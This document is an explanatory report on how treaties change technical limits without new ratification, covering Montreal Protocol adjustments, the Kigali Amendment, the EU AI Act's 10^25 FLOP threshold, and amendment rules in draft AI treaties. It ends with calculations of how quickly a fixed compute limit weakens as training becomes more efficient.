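The protocol, signed in 1987, protects the layer of ozone in the stratosphere that absorbs ultraviolet radiation. Scientists had found in the 1970s that some man-made chemicals destroy this ozone, which lets more ultraviolet radiation reach the ground and cause skin cancer and cataracts. The best known of these chemicals are the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and foam. The protocol limits how much of each chemical a party may produce and consume. Consumption means production plus imports minus exports.

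### Adjustments and amendments

The power to bind everyone covers only part of the treaty. Under Article 2(9), reprinted in *The Ozone Treaties* (2025), the parties can adjust the limits and dates for chemicals the protocol already controls, as well as the values that measure how much harm each chemical does. They need an amendment to add a chemical or a new kind of duty.

| | Adjustment | Amendment |
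|---|---|---|
| What it can change | Limits, dates and harm values for listed chemicals | The list of chemicals, the parties' duties, the voting rules |
| Adoption if consensus fails | Two thirds of those voting, with majorities of both developing and developed parties | Two thirds of those voting |
| Acceptance | None needed | Ratification |
| Entry into force | Six months after notice, unless the decision sets another date | 90 days after two thirds of the parties ratify, unless the protocol provides otherwise |
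| Parties bound | All | Only those that ratify |

The parties often use both at the same meeting. In September 1997 they adopted three sets of adjustments and a separate amendment, and the United Nations announced them in a single notice. They have adopted five amendments in all, and the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists adjustments from seven meetings between 1990 and 2018. (UNEP is the UN Environment Programme, and the secretariat is the treaty's staff.)

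No acceptance stage follows the adoption of an adjustment, and a party that protests is bound just as a silent one is, so the procedure is not tacit acceptance. Bélanger and Morin found that such rules are rare. The ozone treaties do give parties six months to opt out of a different decision, the list of products containing CFCs that the parties will not import from non-parties.

### How the parties adopt an adjustment

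At least every four years, the parties must assess the existing limits using scientific, environmental, technical and economic evidence. They convene expert panels at least a year before each assessment, and the panels have a year to report. Any adjustment must be based on these assessments, and the secretariat must circulate the proposal six months before the meeting that will consider it.

At the meeting the parties must make "every effort" to reach consensus. If they fail, they can adopt the adjustment by vote if two thirds of those voting support it, including a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the developed ones.

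If 148 developing and 50 developed parties vote, which is roughly the present split, an adjustment needs 132 votes. The developing countries could supply all 132, but at least 26 developed countries must also agree, so 25 developed countries can block an adjustment. The separate requirement for a developing-country majority adds nothing here, because even with all 50 developed votes, an adjustment needs 82 developing ones, which is more than half. That requirement mattered more in 1990, when far fewer developing countries had joined.

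Under the 1987 rule, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2*, the two-thirds majority had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals, which favoured the industrial countries that used most of them. In the London Amendment, set out in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1990), governments replaced this requirement with the two majorities.

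The parties appear never to have used the vote. They adopted even the 2007 adjustment by consensus, although it sped up the phase-out of hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), a large group of CFC substitutes. So the rule has probably never bound a government that formally voted no. It may still have influenced negotiations, because a lone opponent knows that refusing to agree would not exempt it from the adjustment.

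### CFCs: from a 50 per cent cut to a ban

The original protocol would have halved CFC use by the end of the 1990s. Two adjustments turned this into a ban from 1996. The table shows each limit for developed countries, as a share of their 1986 level, and the date it was due to start.

| Limit | 1987 text | After London, 1990 | After Copenhagen, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | July 1989 | July 1989 | July 1989 |
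| 80 per cent | July 1993 | Dropped | – |
| 50 per cent | July 1998 | January 1995 | Dropped |
| 25 per cent | – | – | January 1994 |
| 15 per cent | – | January 1997 | Dropped |
| Zero | – | January 2000 | January 1996 |

The limits apply to a total weighted by damage to ozone, in which a tonne of CFC-11 counts as one tonne and a tonne of CFC-115 as 0.6. For a country whose weighted consumption was 100,000 tonnes in 1986, the original text would have allowed a total of about 435,000 tonnes from 1994 to 1999, the London schedule 245,000, and the Copenhagen schedule 50,000 plus any uses that the parties agreed were essential.

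The London schedule, in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Annex I* (1990), was temporarily looser than the one it replaced, because it dropped the 20 per cent cut due in July 1993 and left the limit at the 1986 level until 1995. It also committed the parties to a review in 1992 aimed at speeding up the reductions, which led to the Copenhagen adjustments.

An adjustment takes effect six months after the UN's notice, so the interval from adoption is longer than six months. The London adjustments, adopted on 29 June 1990, took effect on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The Copenhagen adjustments took effect on 22 September 1993, ten months after adoption, according to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook*. A third set, adopted in December 1995, took effect just under eight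 months later, based on the dates in the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996).

An adjustment that binds every party can still set different requirements for different parties. Developing countries whose use of CFCs and halons (chemicals used in fire extinguishers) was below 0.3 kilograms per person could follow the London schedule ten years late. Their ban on CFCs began in 2010, and the faster Copenhagen dates never applied to them. The Stockholm Convention lets a country that needs more time refuse a listing, whereas the Montreal Protocol's parties negotiated the extra time in advance and wrote it into the limits.

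### The Kigali Amendment

Many manufacturers replaced CFCs and HCFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. HFCs were not on the protocol's lists, so the parties could not limit them by adjustment and instead adopted an amendment at Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016.

Most developed countries had to cut HFC consumption to 90 per cent of their baseline in 2019 and must reach 15 per cent by 2036. Most developing countries must freeze consumption from 2024 and cut it to 20 per cent by 2045. A second group must freeze consumption from 2028 and cut it to 15 per cent by 2047.

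Ratification has been steady but slow. At the parties' meeting in late 2024, 160 of the 198 had ratified, and the head of the UNEP Ozone Secretariat urged the rest to do so by the amendment's tenth anniversary in October 2026. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/17* (2025) records 169 ratifications in November 2025. The International Institute of Refrigeration's *Madagascar joins global effort against climate change as 174th country to ratify* (2026) reports that Madagascar ratified on 10 August 2026. That left 24 parties outside the amendment.

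By contrast, the Copenhagen adjustments bound every party in ten months. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the advantage of adjustments, because the Kigali Amendment added a new class of chemicals for a new purpose, protecting the climate, and governments had good reason to want a separate decision on that. The delay has also had less effect than it would appear from the count, since the later group of developing countries has no limit before 2028. But the freeze for the earlier group began in 2024, and the amendment did not bind Madagascar, which is in that group, until 8 November 2026.

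A state that ratifies the Kigali Amendment accepts that the other parties can tighten its HFC limits later, because HFCs then become controlled substances subject to Article 2(9). The parties have not yet used that power. A party to the Protocol that never ratifies the amendment presumably has no HFC limit to adjust.

### Why states accepted a rule with no exit

One reason is that the power is narrow. A state joining the protocol could see which chemicals the parties might restrict further, and nobody could add another without that state's ratification. The 1987 text was less clear, because it also provided that decisions on new chemicals would take effect after a two-thirds vote. The London Amendment deleted that sentence.

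The adjustment power covers a narrow subject, but the parties can use it to impose severe cuts. A government that ratified in 1988 had agreed to halve its CFC use, and within five years the other parties could oblige it to stop altogether. The advance-consent argument is therefore only partly convincing here, because the government knew which industry was at risk but the treaty did not limit how far the parties could cut its permitted use.

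The parties could tolerate that risk because substitutes were available. Companies could switch to HCFCs and later HFCs, so a tighter CFC limit mostly meant converting factories and equipment sooner. Where substitutes were lacking, the parties allowed exemptions for essential uses. In 2018 they used an adjustment to relax the HCFC rules slightly, letting the small amount still allowed go to more uses, such as rocket engine manufacture.

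Funding mattered most to developing countries. The London Amendment created the Multilateral Fund, through which developed countries pay the "agreed incremental costs", the extra costs of compliance that the parties agree to cover. A developing country that can't comply because it has not received the money or technology may notify the secretariat. The parties then can't start non-compliance proceedings against it until they have considered the problem at their next meeting. When the parties sped up the HCFC phase-out in 2007, they also agreed that funding should be "stable and sufficient".

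Trade limits discouraged states from staying outside the Protocol. From 1990, parties had to ban CFC imports from non-parties, and from 1993 they had to ban exports to them, unless a meeting of the parties found that the non-party was complying anyway. For this purpose, a state counts as a non-party for any chemical whose limits it has not accepted. The bans therefore also put pressure on states that delay ratifying an amendment, though the ban on HFC trade with states outside the Kigali Amendment starts only in 2033.

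A party can leave the protocol, but it may not be able to do so in time to avoid an adjustment. It may give notice only once the first CFC limit has applied to it for four years, and its withdrawal takes effect a year later. The original parties could therefore leave in July 1994 at the earliest, six months after the 25 per cent limit began. The protocol also allows no reservations, so a state could not copy Iceland, which left the whaling convention and returned on better terms.

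Not all of these reasons applied at the start. The 1987 text made adjustments binding on every party three years before the fund existed, so the fund can't explain why the first signatories accepted the rule, though it probably helps explain why many developing countries joined later. The first signatories had the narrow adjustment power, the trade limits and, if they were large consumers, a vote weighted in their favour. Because the parties adopted these protections together or within a few years of each other, the protocol's record can't show which of them a treaty could do without.

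### A US court and the parties' later decisions

Methyl bromide, a pesticide that farmers inject into soil before planting, had no comparable substitute for many crops. In 1997 the parties adjusted the protocol to end its production and consumption in developed countries by 2005, except for "critical uses". The parties agree on these exemptions through ordinary decisions at their meetings, rather than through adjustments or amendments.

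The United States asked for about 10,000 tonnes for 2005. The parties deadlocked in November 2003, then met again in March 2004 and allowed 8,942 tonnes. Of this, 7,659 tonnes could be newly produced or imported, and the rest had to come from existing stocks. The parties also decided that governments should take available stocks into account and minimise use.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) authorised the full 7,659 tonnes without disclosing how large the stocks were, and also let other users draw on them. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued the agency, arguing that it had broken the parties' decisions and therefore US law.

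In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency*, a federal appeals court rejected the claim. It held that the decisions "are not 'law' within the meaning of the Clean Air Act" and that federal courts can't enforce them (Randolph and Edwards, 2006). Judge Randolph's opinion describes the critical-use clause as an "agreement to agree" and the later decisions as political commitments, which governments enforce through negotiation. The court did not need to decide whether the EPA had departed from the decisions.

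The case did not decide whether adjustments are enforceable in the United States. Both sides agreed that the methyl bromide decisions were not adjustments, and the court noted that Congress had defined the protocol in the Clean Air Act to include "adjustments adopted by the Parties". An adjustment therefore has a basis in US statute that those decisions lacked. The ruling also did not cancel any American obligation to other countries.

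However, some of the court's reasoning could also be used against adjustments that take effect automatically in US law. Randolph warned that treating the decisions as law would raise serious constitutional questions, because Congress would have given lawmaking power to an international body or allowed changes to a treaty without the Senate's approval. But the court avoided the constitutional question by reading the statute narrowly, and a case note, *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency. 464 F.3d 1* (2017), treats these remarks as dicta, comments that do not bind later courts. Judge Edwards, concurring, called the holding "precise and limited".

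After the 1997 adjustment, Congress required the EPA to follow the protocol's methyl bromide schedule as it stood on 21 October 1998 and barred it from being stricter. A later adjustment that brought the deadline forward would have bound the United States internationally, but the EPA would have needed a new law from Congress to adopt it.

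## AI rules and draft AI treaties: how thresholds would change

No treaty in force sets a compute threshold for AI. The European Union has one in its legislation, and researchers have written others into draft treaties. Most of these texts let a small body, such as a commission or a council of a few states, change the threshold. Tacit acceptance is already used for AI, most clearly in rules on self-driving vehicles.

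### The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU market. Under Article 51 (artificialintelligenceact.eu), a model is presumed to be that capable if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

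Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. It mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons. The Commission makes the change through a delegated act, a type of EU law that it adopts itself under a power delegated by the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where the member governments vote.

*Article 97* of the EU AI Act sets out the steps. The Commission consults experts from every member state, adopts the act and notifies Parliament and the Council. They have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. The act takes effect only if neither objects, but it can take effect before the period ends if both tell the Commission they will not object.

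Under the EU's founding treaties, Parliament needs a majority of all its members, currently 361 of 720, to object to a new threshold, and the Council needs a qualified majority of governments. A single government therefore can't block the threshold, and it can't opt out.

This is EU legislation, not a treaty amendment. Parliament and the Council have delegated a lawmaking power and kept a veto over its use, so the new number takes effect if neither objects. The procedure closely resembles tacit acceptance with a blocking objection, but no state takes on a new treaty obligation by staying silent.

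The delegation itself also renews tacitly. It runs for five years from 1 August 2024 and is extended for another five unless Parliament or the Council opposes this at least three months before the term ends. Either can revoke the delegation at any time, but acts already in force remain valid.

A delegated act should be quicker than ordinary legislation, though the difference can be small. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the ordinary procedure, which involved opinions from the European Central Bank and two advisory committees, a position from Parliament and a decision by the Council. The process took less than eight months from the Commission's proposal in November 2025. The objection period for a delegated act can itself last six months.

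### Has the Commission used the power?

The compute threshold in Article 51 of the EU AI Act has apparently not been changed. The text still had the original figure of 10^25 floating-point operations in September 2026, although governments had been asking for a change for more than a year.

Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported revising the threshold and giving developers a way to rebut the presumption. The Commission planned to brief governments that September and preferred to keep the threshold separate from its wider simplification of digital law.

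In February 2026 the European Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the AI Act's 10^25 FLOP threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But two months later the Commission still hadn't committed to an update. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months, and the rules were due to become enforceable in August.

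The objection period can't have caused this delay, because it starts only once the Commission adopts an act. Similarly, no party proposed adding anything to the chemical weapons lists for two decades. The EU at least assigns updates to a body with permanent staff and a legal duty to act, but the words "when necessary" give that body a lot of discretion.

There is also disagreement about whether the threshold should rise or fall, which a faster amendment procedure would not settle. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it if it is meant to catch models above a fixed level of danger, because developers can reach that level with less computation. If the aim is to catch only the most advanced models, the growth of training runs is a reason to raise it. Article 51 gives some support to both readings, since it mentions algorithmic improvements but also calls for the threshold to "reflect the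 state of the art". France and Germany were asking for an increase, and industry lobbyists have proposed 10^26.

### Self-driving vehicles

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. Article 34 bis, a recent amendment, treats this requirement as satisfied while a vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with the relevant technical rules and with domestic law on its operation.

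Article 49 of the convention uses an unusually pure form of tacit acceptance because, unlike SOLAS, it doesn't require an adoption vote first. Any party can propose an amendment, which the UN Secretary-General sends to all the others. They then have twelve months to reject it or ask for a conference. If fewer than a third do either, the amendment takes effect for the other parties six months after that period ends. In practice, a UN forum on road safety agrees the text.

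The Secretary-General circulated Article 34 bis in January 2021, and it entered into force on 14 July 2022, after the 18 months that Article 49 prescribes. Governments had little reason to object, because the article applies only on the territory of a state whose own rules allow automated driving. A government that opposes driverless cars can accept the article and still keep them off its roads. A compute threshold would be harder for governments to accept without objecting, because it would restrict what companies do in their home countries.

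A separate 1958 agreement covers the technical rules for vehicles. Its parties adopt a new regulation by a four-fifths majority of those voting. The regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months, and it doesn't bind any party that objected. Amendments to a regulation follow much the same timetable, but the one-fifth threshold counts only the parties that apply the regulation.

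UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane-keeping, took effect this way in January 2021. It let cars drive themselves on motorways at up to 60 km/h. In June 2022 governments adopted an amendment that raised the limit to 130 km/h, and it took effect in January 2023 without ratification. This is probably the closest existing parallel to updating a compute threshold, because governments changed a number in a technical rule on AI within about seven months. It was an easy case, though, because the change relaxed a limit and carmakers wanted it.

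A much broader UN regulation, covering automated driving systems in general, was due for a vote in June 2026. On that timetable, its objection period would close around the end of 2026 and it could take effect in early 2027.

The United States and China, the two countries whose participation an AI treaty would need most, are not parties to the 1968 convention or the 1958 agreement, so they have stayed out of both tacit procedures for automated driving. They belong instead to a 1998 vehicle agreement, which works by consensus and leaves each government to put the resulting standards into its own law.

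### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, a 46-member human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The convention has one of the strictest amendment rules of any treaty discussed so far. Any party, the Council's Committee of Ministers or the conference of the parties can propose an amendment. Under Article 28, an amendment the Committee of Ministers approves enters into force 30 days after all parties have accepted it.

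The convention's amendment rule requires explicit acceptance by every party, so any party can block an amendment, even by never replying. The convention has no annex with an easier rule. This does little harm at present, because the convention sets out general principles on human rights, democracy and the rule of law and contains no compute threshold or other technical number that could go out of date. If the parties wanted a threshold, they would do better to put it in a new protocol with its own amendment rule than in the main text.

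### A draft treaty with a limit of 10^24 FLOP

The most detailed rules for changing a compute threshold are in two drafts by people who want to stop the development of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. The first, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. The draft is offered as an illustration. It states that its drafters are not policymakers or well versed in international law, and that its numbers are best guesses.

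Article IV of the draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold, and any further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP. Governments would have to report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in advance to a new International Superintelligence Agency. If the agency didn't reply within 30 days, its silence would count as approval, whereas tacit amendment procedures treat the silence of states as acceptance. The agency could extend the 30-day period as often as it liked.

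The agency's technical staff could propose a new threshold, and its Executive Council would decide. The Council would have 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten others elected for two-year terms. If it did not reach consensus within 24 hours, it would decide by a majority of those present and voting, and the permanent members would have no veto.

If inaction "poses a security risk", the Director-General, who heads the staff, could change the threshold immediately. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. None of the treaties in earlier sections gives one official that much power over a central limit.

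All of this is delegation to the agency, not tacit acceptance. A state without a seat on the Council would have no formal say, and the draft provides no opt-out. A party could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its larger clusters of AI chips. Other states could still use force against it if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence.

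The advance-consent argument looks weak here. A government joining the treaty would know that the Council could change the 10^24 limit, but not by how much, because the draft sets no floor or ceiling. The Montreal Protocol is similarly open-ended, since its parties turned a 50 per cent cut in CFCs into a ban. But all the protocol's parties can vote on adjustments, which need a two-thirds majority, whereas eight of the 15 Council members could set the AI limit for everyone.

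The Council would need a two-thirds majority to exempt a particular activity, such as training medical AI, from the limit, but only a simple majority to raise the limit for all activities. A government that lacked the votes for a narrow exemption could therefore ask for a general increase instead, which the drafters presumably did not intend.

The emergency power has two gaps. It covers any "changes" to the threshold, including increases, although it's hard to see how keeping a limit in place for another month would pose a security risk. And nothing stops the Director-General from making the same change again when the 30 days run out. If a Council majority refused to confirm the first change, it could still face a second, and dismissing the Director-General would take a two-thirds majority.

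The drafters expect that a real treaty might leave the thresholds out of the main text and settle them separately, as nuclear inspection arrangements are under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They put the thresholds in the articles to make the draft more concrete. Moving them to an annex would change the procedure for revising them, because under the draft the Conference of the Parties, where every state has a vote, revises annexes. The drafters would have to choose between that rule and the quick Council vote.

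### Two paragraphs that don't fit together

The same draft also contains a form of tacit acceptance, but it is unclear when it applies. Article XIV of the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft covers amendments to the treaty's main text, including any change to voting procedures or to the purposes of the articles. A third of the parties must support considering an amendment. Two paragraphs then give different tests for approving it.

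Paragraph 4 requires acceptance by all parties, "with no negative votes". Under paragraph 5, a proposal that the Executive Council recommends counts as approved unless a party rejects it within 90 days. Suppose 60 of the treaty's 100 parties accept an amendment in writing and the other 40 never answer. The amendment fails under paragraph 4, because the other 40 have not accepted it, but passes under paragraph 5 if the Council has recommended it.

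One way to reconcile paragraphs 4 and 5 is to count 90 days of silence as the acceptance that paragraph 4 requires, if the Council has recommended the amendment. Without that recommendation, every party would have to accept expressly. This reading would explain the paragraphs' order. It would also let parties amend the treaty's main text by silence, which few of the older treaties allow. The International Health Regulations do, but they let a state reject an amendment for itself alone.

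Paragraph 5 may instead have been meant only for technical changes. The 90-day rule closely resembles the simplified procedure in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which covers annexes and technical matters. But the first paragraph of Article XIV already lets the agency's staff make technical changes with a Council majority, so paragraph 5 would then add very little.

 The shortcut is the more natural reading, but states would want the text to settle the point before they signed.

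On either reading, one rejection defeats the proposal. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an objection only moves the decision to a conference that can vote, a step the draft leaves out. Under the draft's rule, Russia's objection to the Novichok listing would have blocked it instead of delaying it by eight months.

### The version led by the United States and China

In November 2025 four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published a revised text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It keeps the same compute limits and much of the same wording, but replaces the 15-member Council with one that initially includes only the United States and China. Other states could join later.

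| | Draft published with the book | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary change to a threshold | Staff propose it, and a Council majority approves it | The technical body makes it, and any Council member can veto it |
| Emergency change | Lapses after 30 days unless a Council majority approves it | Lapses after 30 days unless every Council member approves it |
| Amendment to the main text | All parties accept it, or none rejects it within 90 days | All Council members agree |
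| Training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Goes ahead if the agency doesn't reply within 30 days | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |

The MIRI draft contains no tacit acceptance by the parties. Its technical body updates the thresholds, but the United States and China, the two members of the Council, can each overrule it and can together rewrite the whole agreement. Other parties can recommend amendments, which the Council doesn't have to adopt. By Helfer's definition, this would be nonconsensual lawmaking for every party except the United States and China, which each have a complete veto.

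Within the Council, the effect of silence depends on the type of change. An ordinary change seems to stand unless the United States or China vetoes it, while an emergency change lapses after 30 days unless both countries approve it. The rule for ordinary changes is uncertain because one article lets the technical body "modify" thresholds and another lets it only propose changes. The draft also sets no deadline for a veto, so a developer could not be sure when a new limit was final.

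Scher and colleagues chose this design because they consider the United States and China essential to any agreement and think the voting rules should reflect that. They also expect that having fewer decision-makers would make the agreement easier to adapt. But they want each change reviewed carefully, because overzealous officials might otherwise impose misguided restrictions on the public.

They also argue that requiring consensus protects the thresholds from short-term pressure to relax them. It does, but it also lets any government block tightening them. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of about three each year. If that continued, a limit that stayed at 10^24 FLOP would allow steadily more capable models, and a government that wanted a looser rule could get one by vetoing every update.

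The draft treaty would slow the fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability, mainly by banning most research on better algorithms. The limit also starts low, to leave a buffer. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, three times the limit. The technical body would test models trained below the limit, so it should notice if they were becoming more capable. This improves on the chemical weapons treaty, whose staff can't propose changes to the lists, but it doesn't address the veto.

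The MIRI draft would let two states rewrite rules that bind the other parties. Scher and colleagues still expect most countries to join because of the influence of the United States and China, helped by security benefits, access to AI infrastructure and, if necessary, sanctions. Non-parties would also find it very hard to buy AI chips. The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade with non-parties, but it gave developing countries a vote and a fund. Most governments would have less control under the MIRI draft than under the Protocol, and would need to join with more trust.

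Scher and colleagues suggest that drafters could add something like the Chemical Weapons Convention's simplified procedure for technical changes. They don't explain how that procedure would fit with the Council's veto. If the parties as a whole could approve a threshold by silence, the United States or China would presumably want to keep the right to block it.

### A threshold that triggers audits

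A compute threshold can also trigger oversight instead of a ban. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten, 2025) proposes a "conditional AI safety treaty", under which training above a threshold would require close oversight. An international network of national AI safety institutes would supervise audits of the models and of the companies' security and governance. If the institutes found the risks unacceptable, they could pause development.

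The parties again delegate a decision, but here it is mainly the judgment about each model. The threshold only determines which models the institutes examine. If it is too low, they waste time auditing harmless models, which does much less harm than banning them. But a dangerous model could escape the audit altogether if the threshold is too high, so someone would still have to keep it current. The proposal aims for a structure that can adapt to new research.

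### When should a limit be relaxed?

Both superintelligence drafts specify who can change the limit but include little about when it should rise. Finke (2026) addresses this question in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assuming a compute limit like MIRI's and an agreement between China and the NATO countries. Finke looked at earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and ozone, and found none with specific criteria for ending the treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Most only have rules for a state that wants to leave.

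Scher and colleagues suggest possible conditions for lifting the restrictions, including an expert consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work, and a globally monitored project to develop AI. Finke sees problems with both. Governments may weigh the risks differently from an expert council and may refuse to join an agreement that lets the council decide. A global project would need perhaps unprecedented cooperation, so that condition might never be met. Any state whose participation was required could also keep the restrictions in place by refusing to take part.

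Other conditions are easier to check but less informative. A long period without AI accidents would be weak evidence that more powerful systems were safe, and someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause accidents on purpose. A fixed expiry date is the simplest option, but companies that expected the limit to end could spend the time preparing to race.

Finke therefore recommends postponing the choice. The limit would apply for five years while a new organisation worked out conditions for relaxing it. The parties would then have to agree to those conditions. Finke prefers this to letting the organisation decide alone, because governments will differ in how much they worry about AI, and the organisation's conditions could be too strict or too lax for some of them. As a fallback, the treaty could name a smaller group of states whose agreement would be enough.

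So the organisation proposes and the parties explicitly accept. If they don't accept, Finke's plan allows them to agree to extend the first phase by two years or to end the agreement, but they might not agree on either. The limit would then probably expire, since the agreement is supposed to end after five years. A government that wanted to be free of the limit would therefore only have to keep refusing. MIRI's draft has the opposite default, because it has no end date and its limits stay in place until the Council changes them.

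Finke would also let a state withdraw with four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, compared with 12 months in the two superintelligence drafts. Finke bases this figure on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to catch up and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of such a data centre so far took about four months, so a longer notice period could leave the parties behind. If no outside country had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would drop the withdrawal clause.

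Scher and colleagues would rather limit what AI systems can do than how much computation goes into them. A limit on capabilities would not need updating each time algorithms improved. They settled for computation because nobody can yet reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it. Finke thinks limits on capabilities may be possible, but points out that nobody has defined capability levels in a way that developers couldn't game. Finke sees more promise in combining a limit that is easier to verify, such as one on computation, with conditions for relaxing it.

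## An AI compute threshold under each procedure

A fixed limit on computation gets weaker every year as training becomes more efficient. Suppose a treaty has 100 parties and an annex that bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, the limit in both superintelligence drafts, and the treaty's experts want to lower that limit to keep up. How well the treaty works depends on how far the old limit weakens before the new one takes effect, and on which states can stop the change.

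### How fast a fixed limit weakens

Suppose the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year. After t years, a developer who stays just under the limit can build a model that would have needed g^t times as much computation at the start. With g = 3 and a two-year delay, the factor is 3^2 = 9. A training run of 10^24 FLOP can then match a model that originally needed 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and the parties would have to cut the limit to a ninth of its original value to make it as strict as before.

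The most useful recent estimate of g is in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), in which Anson Ho reviews earlier estimates and gives a best guess of 10, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. Unlike most estimates, it is meant to cover all of training, including the later stages that teach a model to reason. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Companies publish little about how much computation they use, and models tuned to do well on benchmarks can make progress look faster than it is.

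Lower estimates mostly rest on older or smaller models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 in which the computation needed halved every 8.4 months, which implies a g of about 2.7. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on each year's public methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computation needed by a factor of 12, and better models cut it by a factor of 3.7. If those gains multiply, g is about 1.9. However, the largest training run used 10^19 FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the treaty limit.

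Newer models give higher figures. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the model that reached each level of capability with the least computation between 2023 and 2025, and gets 16 or 60 depending on how it combines the levels. This is close to the measure a treaty needs, since the worry is that someone under the limit will match a model that once took far more computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gets 6. It estimates how much capability extra computation adds within one family of models, then attributes the rest of the progress at the frontier to efficiency. The result depends heavily on the family chosen, with a g of 4 for Meta's Llama 2 models and 20 for its Llama 3.1 models.

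Progress can also come in jumps. In September 2026, the AI company Magic announced in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* that it had matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open-weight model, with about a fiftieth of the computation. The training run used around half as much computation as GPT-3's did in 2020, well under 10^24 FLOP. Treaty inspectors relying on an average annual rate of progress would not have expected this jump.

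A working treaty might lower g, even without the research ban in MIRI's draft. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains from 2017 to 2023 to two innovations that help more as runs get larger. Epoch AI describes one of the paper's comparisons, in which a newer design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If much of the progress works like that, a cap that stops runs from growing would also slow the drift, and g^t would overstate it. Some of the remaining progress comes from training small models on the output of large ones, which can't make them better than the best existing large model.

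On the other hand, g may be rising now. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the prediction error of OpenAI's base models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. A forum post, *gw's Shortform* (2026), attributes this to OpenAI failing to scale up pretraining for two years and then applying two years of research at once. If so, the trend before 2026 was slower than the underlying rate of progress, and the trend since has been faster. Either way, 10 seems a reasonable central estimate for g, but it would be a mistake to design a treaty that works only if that estimate is right.

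### What each timetable costs

The drift figures below are new calculations from the formula, not published estimates, and assume that g stays constant. The table includes a column for 3 because drafters of AI treaties have often used that figure.

| Timetable | Length | g = 2 | g = 3 | g = 10 | g = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship safety, from adoption to entry into force | 18 months | 2.8 | 5.2 | 32 | 350 |
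| Novichok listing, from proposal to entry into force | 600 days | 3.1 | 6.1 | 44 | 620 |
| Ozone adjustment, from notice to entry into force | 6 months | 1.4 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 7.1 |
| Emergency change, time to confirm it | 30 days | 1.06 | 1.09 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

If g is 10, a run of 10^24 FLOP at the end of the ship-safety timetable's 18 months could match what took 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP on the day of adoption, which is more than three times the EU's threshold. According to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the cluster size at which its draft starts monitoring, would take 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. After the 18 months, the same chips would need only about 23 days to produce a model as capable as one trained with 10^24 FLOP at adoption.

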